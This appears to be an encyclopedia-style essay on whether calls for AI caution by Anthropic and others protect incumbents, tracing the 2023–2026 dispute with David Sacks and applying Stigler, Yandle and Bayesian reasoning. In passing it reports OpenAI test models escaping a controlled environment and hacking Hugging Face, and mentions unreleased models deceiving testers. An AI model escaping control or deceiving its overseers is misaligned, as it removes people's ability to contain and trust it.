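# Are calls for caution about AI a defence of those already in power?

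## The dispute over calls for caution, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, executives and campaigners have publicly called for caution about artificial intelligence, arguing that developers and governments should slow, test, limit or supervise it because of its risks. Many of the best-known calls come from people who run leading AI companies, and opponents say the warnings protect those companies, or the governments and experts around them, from challengers. They usually call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. One reply is that AI itself may put too much power into a few hands, and that people who fear this fear the leading companies and governments first.

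### Terms

An incumbent is a company, government or group that holds a leading position and could lose it to a challenger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia is also an incumbent and takes the opposing side in much of the dispute, so there are incumbents among both the advocates and the opponents of new rules.

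A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026 the standard examples are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Being a frontier developer depends heavily on compute, meaning the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models. Few companies can afford enough of it.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers of closed models, including Anthropic, keep the parameters private and sell access to the models instead.

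Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations become able to decide important matters without effective checks. The idea is broader than market share. A government that used AI to watch every citizen, with no court able to stop it, would have concentrated power even if a hundred firms competed to sell it the software.

### The parties

Anthropic has asked for regulation longer than its rivals have. A spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the company had been doing so for several years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark are its main public voices on the subject. Other companies moved closer to this position during 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an international body to set protocols for new models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk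 endorsed the idea (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

The most persistent accuser on the other side is David Sacks, a San Francisco venture capitalist who served as President Donald Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The investor Gavin Baker has made a similar case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks industry leaders have exaggerated the risks. Many startups that build on cheap open-weight models also oppose restrictions, because they would have to pay frontier developers for access if those models disappeared.

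Safety groups want caution but often distrust the companies that ask for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk wastes the political will for action. METR, a different kind of safety group, is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates models. Amodei has proposed it as an outside check on his own company, Anthropic.

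Other critics are mainly concerned about corporate power. Sarah Shoker, formerly head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way, such as the use of AI in killing people in war. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal government's model-testing agency, observed that the companies were proposing to write their own auditing parameters and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he has a professional stake in how companies arrange such audits, but readers can check his observation against the proposals.

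The US government is also involved in the dispute, and its position has been inconsistent. The agency Stosz led, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025 and issued a fuller order only in June 2026. The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Some states, led by California, have passed their own AI laws.

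### From the pause letter to the fight over state laws, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their largest models for at least six months. Amodei did not support a pause and still thinks it made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them during one. But he and Altman both went to the Senate that year to ask for regulation, and Altman proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. By October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry, a charge that has changed little since.

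The dispute then turned to state laws. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks, and wrote two public letters about it. In 2025 the White House backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed in Congress, endorsed a major AI bill in California.

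Clark published a short essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", on 13 October 2025. He argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that society had to admit the danger before it could learn to tame the technology and live with it. Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Pietsch quoted both phrases in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

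Clark's essay was about fear and Sacks's answer was mostly about state legislation, so they were partly arguing about different things. Axios' *New AI battle* pointed out that both camps wanted some kind of federal policy. It also accused both sides of hypocrisy, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed Silicon Valley interests themselves, and Anthropic was professing fear while raising and spending billions to advance the technology. The dispute also had a partisan element, since Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president.

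### From transparency to binding rules, June and July 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws that would make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June Amodei announced in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. He had changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had unveiled in April, whose hacking abilities he took as proof that AI had become a matter of national security. He now wanted compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and a government power to block the release of dangerous ones, modelled on aviation safety. He also warned that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies, and that both needed checks on their power.

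Many people in Silicon Valley read the proposal as self-serving. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* described that view as increasingly popular, with Sacks as its champion. Those who held it argued that regulation would make the current leaders the official winners, and that even without regulation the warnings were superb advertising for the models. The newsletter's author rejected this view because Anthropic had a long record of sincere worry, though he granted that rules often end up helping incumbents. A sincere warning can also benefit the company that gives it, and the author found it amusing that a pro-regulation stance had been good for recruitment.

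The disagreement came into the open in July, when the White House accused a Chinese startup of stealing capabilities from an American lab and federal restrictions on open-weight models began to look likely. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing premature restrictions on such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Anthropic never signed, which fed the suspicion that it wanted restrictions for commercial reasons. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. AI Central noted in *Cui Bono*, a blog post about the letter, that the measures he proposed instead also suited Anthropic's commercial position.

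A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared within days. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei and Clark signed it. OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its test models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which partly explains the letter's timing. Altman said on a podcast on 28 July that slowing down might become necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

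The two letters, often treated as rival manifestos, came from different instincts and asked for different things, but both drew support from within the same organisations. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter as a company, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the pacing letter. Meta helped to lead the open-weights coalition, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI lab, signed the pacing letter. A person can want model weights to circulate freely and also want the frontier to advance more slowly, though it is harder to say whether the two are compatible in practice.

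### Baker, Amodei and Sacks, August 2026

In mid-August Baker appeared on "All-In", a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said something like "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story complete nonsense, and Sholto Douglas, a technical lead there, also denied it. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Baker then withdrew the claim but kept his underlying criticism that regulation inevitably concentrates power in a few companies and politicians.

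Amodei, who seldom posts on X, posted there at length on 15 August. He wrote that Baker was offering a false choice between spreading AI widely without rules and concentrating it through rules. He said that Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow frontier companies, itself included, and favour smaller ones. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the compute it needs. Sacks replied on 17 August. He noted, correctly, that Amodei had not personally addressed the alleged remark, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. He also warned that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He summarised the dispute by saying that Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while his own side believed it was "too powerful to centralize".

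The alleged remark should carry no weight, because it reached the public second-hand from unnamed people, the company denied it, and the man who repeated it took it back. The exchange still matters because both men now said they were trying to prevent concentrated power, and each thought the other's policy would bring it about.

### Pacing proposals and the president's answer, September to November 2026

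In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went well beyond his June position. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable, badly aligned swarm of AI agents might do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian states. He mentioned in passing that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Altman and Hassabis backed the call, and Musk and Nadella indicated agreement. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned that autumn and called for a pause.

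Sacks responded on 13 September. He wrote that if companies found their unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability.

The next day President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", said that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres to China's benefit, and said the only guardrail the technology needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Sacks had been arguing for a year that the rules would entrench the companies asking for them, whereas Trump thought that strongly enforced rules would ruin those companies. The same rule cannot do both, which is a good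 reason to examine particular rules and to be wary of verdicts on "regulation" in general.

After that rejection, Trump unveiled a voluntary agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that some of the measures will later become law.

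In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November as a sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more caution than he did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but judged Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate" and complained that outside evaluators had not received all the access the labs had promised.

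Some critics now think Anthropic's proposals would shut out competitors, while others think they would barely restrain Anthropic itself. Almost everyone in the dispute has money or position at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Sacks comes from venture capital. Because such interests are so common, they can't settle whether any one of them is right. The reader has to decide what would distinguish a call for caution that protects the people making it from one that does not.

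## What the accusation says and whose authority it means

People who call a warning about AI "regulatory capture" usually make three claims: that the speaker has an interest in the outcome, that the speaker's proposal would serve that interest, and that the danger is unreal or exaggerated. Each can be true when the other two are false, but people often offer evidence for one as if it proved another.

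### Interest, effect and danger

Suppose the head of an airline reports cracks in the wings of a common airliner that only her rivals fly. She has an interest in the matter. But if she asks for inspections of every aircraft in service, and her own ageing fleet would spend longest in the hangar, her proposal does not serve that interest, and the cracks may be real. Now suppose a retired engineer who owns no shares reports the cracks and wants the model grounded. His proposal would enrich her airline although he has no stake in it, and again the cracks may be real. Or suppose the engineer misread a photograph and asked for an inspection that costs every airline the same. The danger is then imaginary, but he has nothing to gain and no airline gets ahead of another.

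In American meat inspection, industry did profit from a rule against a real danger. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public in 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt's investigators confirmed much of what it described, and Congress passed an inspection law within months. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter piece hostile to AI regulation, retells the story using the economist Patrick Newman's work. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay. They won on that point, and the requirements were extended to their smaller competitors. The newsletter treats this as a warning about AI, which is fair, but the meat was dirty regardless of who gained from the law.

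Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks from May 2025 in which Sacks granted that mass job loss and uncontrollable superintelligence were "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic was hyping them beyond any evidence. He asked why, and concluded that there was an agenda. He was inferring a motive from an exaggeration, so he has to establish the exaggeration first. The evidence has also changed since then. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Sacks himself wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some power for reliability.

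Other critics accept that AI is dangerous. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wrote that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that he took those risks seriously. He objected that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies were coming to decide who could work at the frontier and what research they could pursue. Evidence that AI is dangerous does not rebut this objection, because he already accepts the danger.

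In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of judging corporate talk and concluded that Clark and Amodei were sincere. If he is right, the crudest form of the charge, that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic, is wrong. But a sincere executive can still have a large stake, propose a rule that happens to suit the company, and overestimate the danger.

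### Four versions of the charge

Critics also disagree about whose power the warnings protect. Most name the leading companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in the conservative magazine The American Conservative, allowed that Amodei "may indeed have some benevolent intentions" but maintained that slowing the frontier would create a cartel. It compared his plan with one that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan was meant to cover only firms with at least 50 employees. The parallel is loose, since Amodei has not proposed fixing prices, but it shows that a plan can exempt small firms and still create a cartel among large ones.

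This version has supporters on the right and the left. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, went further than most, writing that no capture was necessary because big business "has custody, as the father of the regulations". On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' news analysis *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the people lobbying hardest for rules had the most money, the most compute and "the most to lose from an AI slowdown". That last point is in tension with the accusation, which depends on those people gaining from a slowdown.

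Some critics mean a network of donors, advocacy groups and evaluators. Sacks told the companies in September to "stop pretending METR is independent". In a Townhall column, the commentator Erick Erickson wrote that the first three accounts to spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post belong to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. Another early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson concluded that Anthropic's owners were funding the movement to regulate it.

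He also disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column, which is no reason to dismiss it, though its facts need checking. For instance, its claim that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round is wrong, because Tallinn did. Both men invested, so the overlap is real. But Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, so he at least was worried about AI before he owned the shares, and he may well have bought them because of that worry. The overlap is still a problem if people from this network end up judging Anthropic's models.

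In the version centred on the state, the companies are instruments of the government. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm a16z, gave the best-known account of this late in Joe Biden's presidency, and PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived it when Amodei called for pacing. Andreessen said officials had told him AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies working closely with the government" and had advised him not to fund AI start-ups. He said the government would protect the chosen companies from competition and dictate what they did. He was recalling private meetings, said he was paraphrasing in part, and has a financial interest because he invests in start-ups. If his account is accurate, it is evidence of what some officials wanted in 2024, but it does not show that any company asked for this arrangement.

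The remaining version of the accusation is that a technical elite trusts only itself. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* illustrates this best, with a parable in which a private company called McBombalds built the atomic bomb. The company supplies the government with a bomb that disarms itself near cities, keeps its own arsenal without that limit, and has Robert Oppenheimer assure everyone that its executives "can be trusted". The parable targets Anthropic's claim to decide how others may use a technology that Anthropic considers comparably dangerous. Sacks made a milder form of the accusation in March 2026, when he suggested that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, as MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026) reported.

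These versions conflict in places and do not add up to one stronger case. In Andreessen's story the state steers the companies, the reverse of ordinary regulatory capture. Evidence that Anthropic's leaders are ideologues weakens the claim that they want a commercial moat. A reader persuaded by the McBombalds parable might well conclude that an elected government should take over the bomb, the outcome Andreessen found horrifying. A critic who switches between versions can answer every reply by blaming someone else, so it helps to ask first which authority the critic means.

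### Stigler's theory and Yandle's alliance

The economic theory behind the charge comes from George Stigler, who later won a Nobel prize. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries seek regulation, whereas many people had assumed that governments impose it on them. He began with what a state can do and a company cannot: hand out public money, forbid new firms to enter a market, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Any of these may be worth a great deal of money to the few firms that benefit.

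The cost is spread over many people, who each lose little. Suppose a licensing rule earns three companies $100 million a year each and costs 200 million customers $2 each. The customers lose $400 million in total, more than the companies gain, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon studying a rule to save $2, while each company will spend several million on lawyers and lobbyists to keep it. Politicians hear from the companies, need their support, and seldom hear from the customers. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had licensed no new major airline since its creation in 1938.

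The later history of that board shows the limits of the theory. Concentrated interests usually have an advantage, but they can lose when enough other people take notice. In 1978 Congress took away the board's power over routes and fares, although most of the big airlines objected, and the board closed a few years later.

Stigler's reasoning also applies to the opponents of regulation. A chipmaker, a venture fund or a large AI developer may save a great deal if a legislature drops a safety rule, while the people who would bear the added risk are as scattered as the customers in the example. An industry that gets rules removed, diluted or left unenforced has achieved weakening capture, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has called corrosive capture. Someone who uses Stigler to explain Anthropic's support for rules therefore has to apply the same reasoning to Nvidia's opposition.

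Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why campaigns for regulation so often include people with nothing to gain. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* took its title from laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups did not need to meet. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, the bootleggers' money could help it pass, and afterwards the Baptists rarely checked who was profiting. The theory works best when the Baptists are sincere, because nobody would believe the bootleggers alone.

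Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. He cast believers in AI catastrophe as the Baptists. The bootleggers, in his account, were chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded a small group of approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source rivals. He added that some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups paid them to attack AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as Baptists. Metcalf discussed the same worry in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in the journal *AI and Society*.

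Yandle's account explains how a coalition can form, but not whether the moralists are right. Alcohol did ruin lives, however much the bootleggers earned. People are also hard to sort into the two groups because one person can belong to both. Amodei appears to believe his warnings and owns part of a company that sells the technology, so both Albergotti's judgement of him and Sacks's are consistent with Yandle's account.

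### Sacks's nine points

Sacks, the main proponent of the charge, stated it most fully in a nine-point reply posted on 17 August 2026. He was answering Amodei's argument, posted two days earlier, that people who equate regulation with capture "underrate the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". Amodei wrote that formal courts can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, because institutions at their best place power in ideas instead of people.

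Sacks opened with the remark that Baker had attributed to Amodei, then turned to regulation. According to 高 (2026), in *分散还是集中？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. Sacks wrote that critics had never opposed all regulation, only an industry's use of rules to wall itself off. He cited Stigler's definition of capture and said that Anthropic understood these dynamics well, having hired several senior AI policy officials from the Biden administration, built a large government affairs department and assembled a network of like-minded organisations to promote its preferred rules in the states and in Washington.

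He then attacked the idea of testing models before release. Besides the "DMV" queues, he predicted that the tests would hurt American companies while China refused the same limits. He also blamed the public's distrust of AI on Anthropic's messages about risk and job losses, and said that this fear came from a small elite at the frontier who thought only they were enlightened enough to control the technology.

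The reply combines the company, network and elite versions, and adds objections that have little to do with capture. If testing causes long queues or gives China an advantage, it is a bad policy even if no company gains from it. The complaint about messaging also has little to do with capture, since a warning can frighten the public and still be accurate.

The straw-man complaint is partly right. Sacks accepts some legal restraint, and in September he relied on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. But Amodei was answering Baker, whose criticism covered regulation in general. Sacks has also stretched the charge to cover quite different designs. Hassabis had suggested a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself under federal supervision. In the podcast remarks that Freedom Bunker quoted, Sacks called the self-regulating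 part "a total fig leaf" for a new government agency and predicted "pure regulatory capture". He may be right, but to show it he would need to explain how the companies would come to control that agency.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture too easily. Too often, they argued, people saw that an industry had gained from a rule and concluded that it must have captured the regulator. They asked for three things in its place:

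- a defensible account of the public interest, stated clearly enough for others to challenge it;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, intended to bring the shift about and effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Critics of AI regulation have partly described what they think the public interest is. Sacks at least outlines it as open competition, a lead over China, and liability when products do damage. But he says little about harms too large for any company to pay for, and the calls for caution are mostly about those harms.

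The shift in policy is harder to find. In December 2026 the United States had no binding federal regime for approving models, and the White House accord had no legal force. California had passed a law that Anthropic supported, and Amodei noted in August that much of the industry had stopped pushing to override every state law. Policy has therefore moved towards what Anthropic asked for, but the company's critics still need to show that this policy moved away from the public's interest. Kahn compared AI rules to food-safety rules, which restaurant chains find easier to follow than small owners do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is plainly better off with such rules than with none. How far AI rules shut out start-ups depends on how the rules are designed.

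Evidence of action is plentiful, since Anthropic lobbies openly and outsiders can verify the hires Sacks listed. The evidence of intent is weaker. The remark Baker repeated would have been some evidence, but he withdrew the story. In September, Sacks proposed another test. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, so they should simply slow down, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company that sincerely feared the technology might also refuse to slow down alone if it expected a rival to overtake it. Their refusal would count against them only if Sacks is right that their lead is safe.

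This standard is harder to apply to Carney's objection. If companies help to draft a rule from the start, there may never have been a better policy for them to change. An investigator would then have to compare the rule with one that officials might have written without the companies, and people will disagree about what that rule would have looked like. Most of the accusation is in any case a forecast, because it concerns agencies that do not exist yet. A forecast can be reasonable without meeting a standard designed for completed cases, provided the people making it do not claim to have already found capture.

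### Extinction, present harms and who writes the rules

Critics of corporate power, who generally want more regulation than Sacks does, suspect instead that talk of extinction is a way to avoid it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models with them replied to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. They said it ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. A *Nature* editorial that June argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served the technology companies' agenda and hindered regulation of present harms.

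The argument has two parts. The first is that if the public and politicians worry about future superintelligence, they will worry less about biased hiring software or the use of AI in war. The second is that a government that makes catastrophic abilities its priority will rely on the leading companies to define the danger, design the tests and choose the testers, because few people outside those companies can test a frontier model for such abilities. Stosz's complaint that companies were writing their own auditing parameters is an example of the second part.

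Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) took the wider argument furthest in *AI Policy for Whom?* They called for an explicitly anti-capitalist AI policy built on redistribution and democratic control of technological infrastructure. Their account of the public interest is much fuller than Sacks's, though many people would reject it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count relies on how journalists and others described the industry's actions, and it cannot show how much those actions changed the rules.

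The claim about attention is the easiest part of the accusation to test. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different kinds of harm.

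Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. If worrying more about one danger meant worrying less about another, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make ordinary people forget present harms, but weaker evidence about politics. Participants saw a few headlines, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Survey respondents can also worry about many things at once, while legislatures have limited time, newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets. Extinction could crowd out other subjects in these institutions without changing how anyone feels about those subjects. The experiments also did not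 examine who writes the rules, so Stosz's complaint has to be judged on other evidence.

Events in 2026 gave the critics another reason to doubt that people have a fixed amount of worry. Jasmine Sun, a writer who appeared in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that September, thought that public anger about data centres had merged with fear of badly aligned agents. She said the left had for years treated safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies, but had now largely got over that distrust. This is one observer's impression of a few busy weeks, but it describes people adding a fear of agents to their existing anger about data centres.

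## How to weigh a warning from someone who may profit from it

Dario Amodei owns part of Anthropic, and most people who know this will trust his warnings less than those of a stranger without shares. That is reasonable up to a point, but critics often go further and treat his stake as proof that he is wrong.

### When a motive is relevant

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about molecules, but the idea's origin stopped mattering once chemists confirmed the ring by other means.

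An ad hominem argument targets the person who makes a claim. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), distinguished two kinds that are common in the dispute over AI. In a circumstantial ad hominem, the critic points to a clash between what someone says and what they do, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The parent may well be a hypocrite, but smoking is still bad for the child. People who ask why Anthropic builds the thing it fears are making a circumstantial ad hominem. In a bias ad hominem, the critic points out that the speaker has something to gain. Many textbooks call both kinds circumstantial.

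Walton did not think it was always fallacious to question a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests. If a lawyer shows that the defendant paid a witness, jurors should trust the witness less, because they have only the witness's word. But the lawyer goes too far by claiming that the testimony must therefore be false, or by using the payment to dismiss a fingerprint that anyone can examine.

A speaker's motive matters most when the speaker's word is the main evidence. Nobody has to trust Amodei about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI admitted it and METR investigated it. But when an employee says that executives are privately afraid, or that an unreleased model deceives the people testing it, outsiders usually can't check, so they have good reason to ask what the employee stands to gain.

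### How far a warning should move a listener

A listener can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much the speaker's motive should matter. The listener compares how likely the warning would be if the danger were serious with how likely it would be if the danger were small. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a listener starts with a 20% chance that the danger is serious. A company that may profit from warning would have a 90% chance of warning if the danger were serious and a 60% chance if it were not. In 100 such situations, the danger is serious in 20, and the company warns in 18 of those. It also warns in 48 of the other 80. The danger is therefore serious in 18 of the 66 situations where the company warns, so hearing a warning raises the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

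Now suppose the speaker would lose by warning, and would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious but only 0.1 if it were not. There are still 18 true warnings but only 8 false alarms, so the chance of serious danger rises to 18 in 26, or about 69%. The company's profit motive made its warning much weaker evidence, but the warning still raised the probability of serious danger.

A warning is evidence against danger only if it is more likely when the danger is small. That could happen if a company hid real dangers for fear of lawsuits and boasted about imaginary ones. If the probability of a warning were 0.6 when the danger is large and 0.9 when it is small, the listener's 20% estimate would fall to about 14%. Anyone who treats Anthropic's warnings as a sign that AI is safe needs to believe something like this about the company. Evidence that it profits from warnings shows only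 that it might warn whether the danger is large or small.

Reassurance from an interested party is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose a chipmaker would play down the danger with probability 0.9 if it were small and 0.8 if it were serious. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance of serious danger should lower that only to about 18% after hearing the chipmaker play it down.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

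Psychologists have tested whether people give more credit to speakers who argue against their own interest. For *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with a criminal who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Other students read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts, but when he argued for leniency, opinion moved slightly the other way.

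*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, separates two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Knowledge bias means that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided picture, so he may be sincerely wrong. Reporting bias means that he knows better but says what suits his audience. Participants learned whether a speaker's background, or his audience, was pro-business or pro-environment, and then read his argument for the environmental side. He persuaded more people, and seemed less biased, when they had expected him to side with business.

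Both experiments measured persuasion, and a persuasive speaker can still be wrong. But the distinction between the two biases helps us judge people who give up money to warn about AI. The sacrifice is good evidence against reporting bias, since few people pay to say what they don't believe. It is little evidence against knowledge bias, because someone who has expected a catastrophe since school might give up a fortune for a belief that is sincere but mistaken.

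### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have become his to keep. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) put his stay at under two months, but he would have left without shares in either case. Anthropic was valued at close to a trillion dollars, so he probably gave up a lot of money, though he gained a huge audience. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, which could lose value in a slowdown or gain it from hype.

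His critics mostly doubted his independence. Townhall reported that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before his post, and Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that sides with David Sacks, took the timing as proof that the launch was planned. It also listed grants from Jaan Tallinn's fund to the groups that spread the post, including $516,000 to Encode AI in 2025, but conceded that no document shows that Tallinn directed any post.

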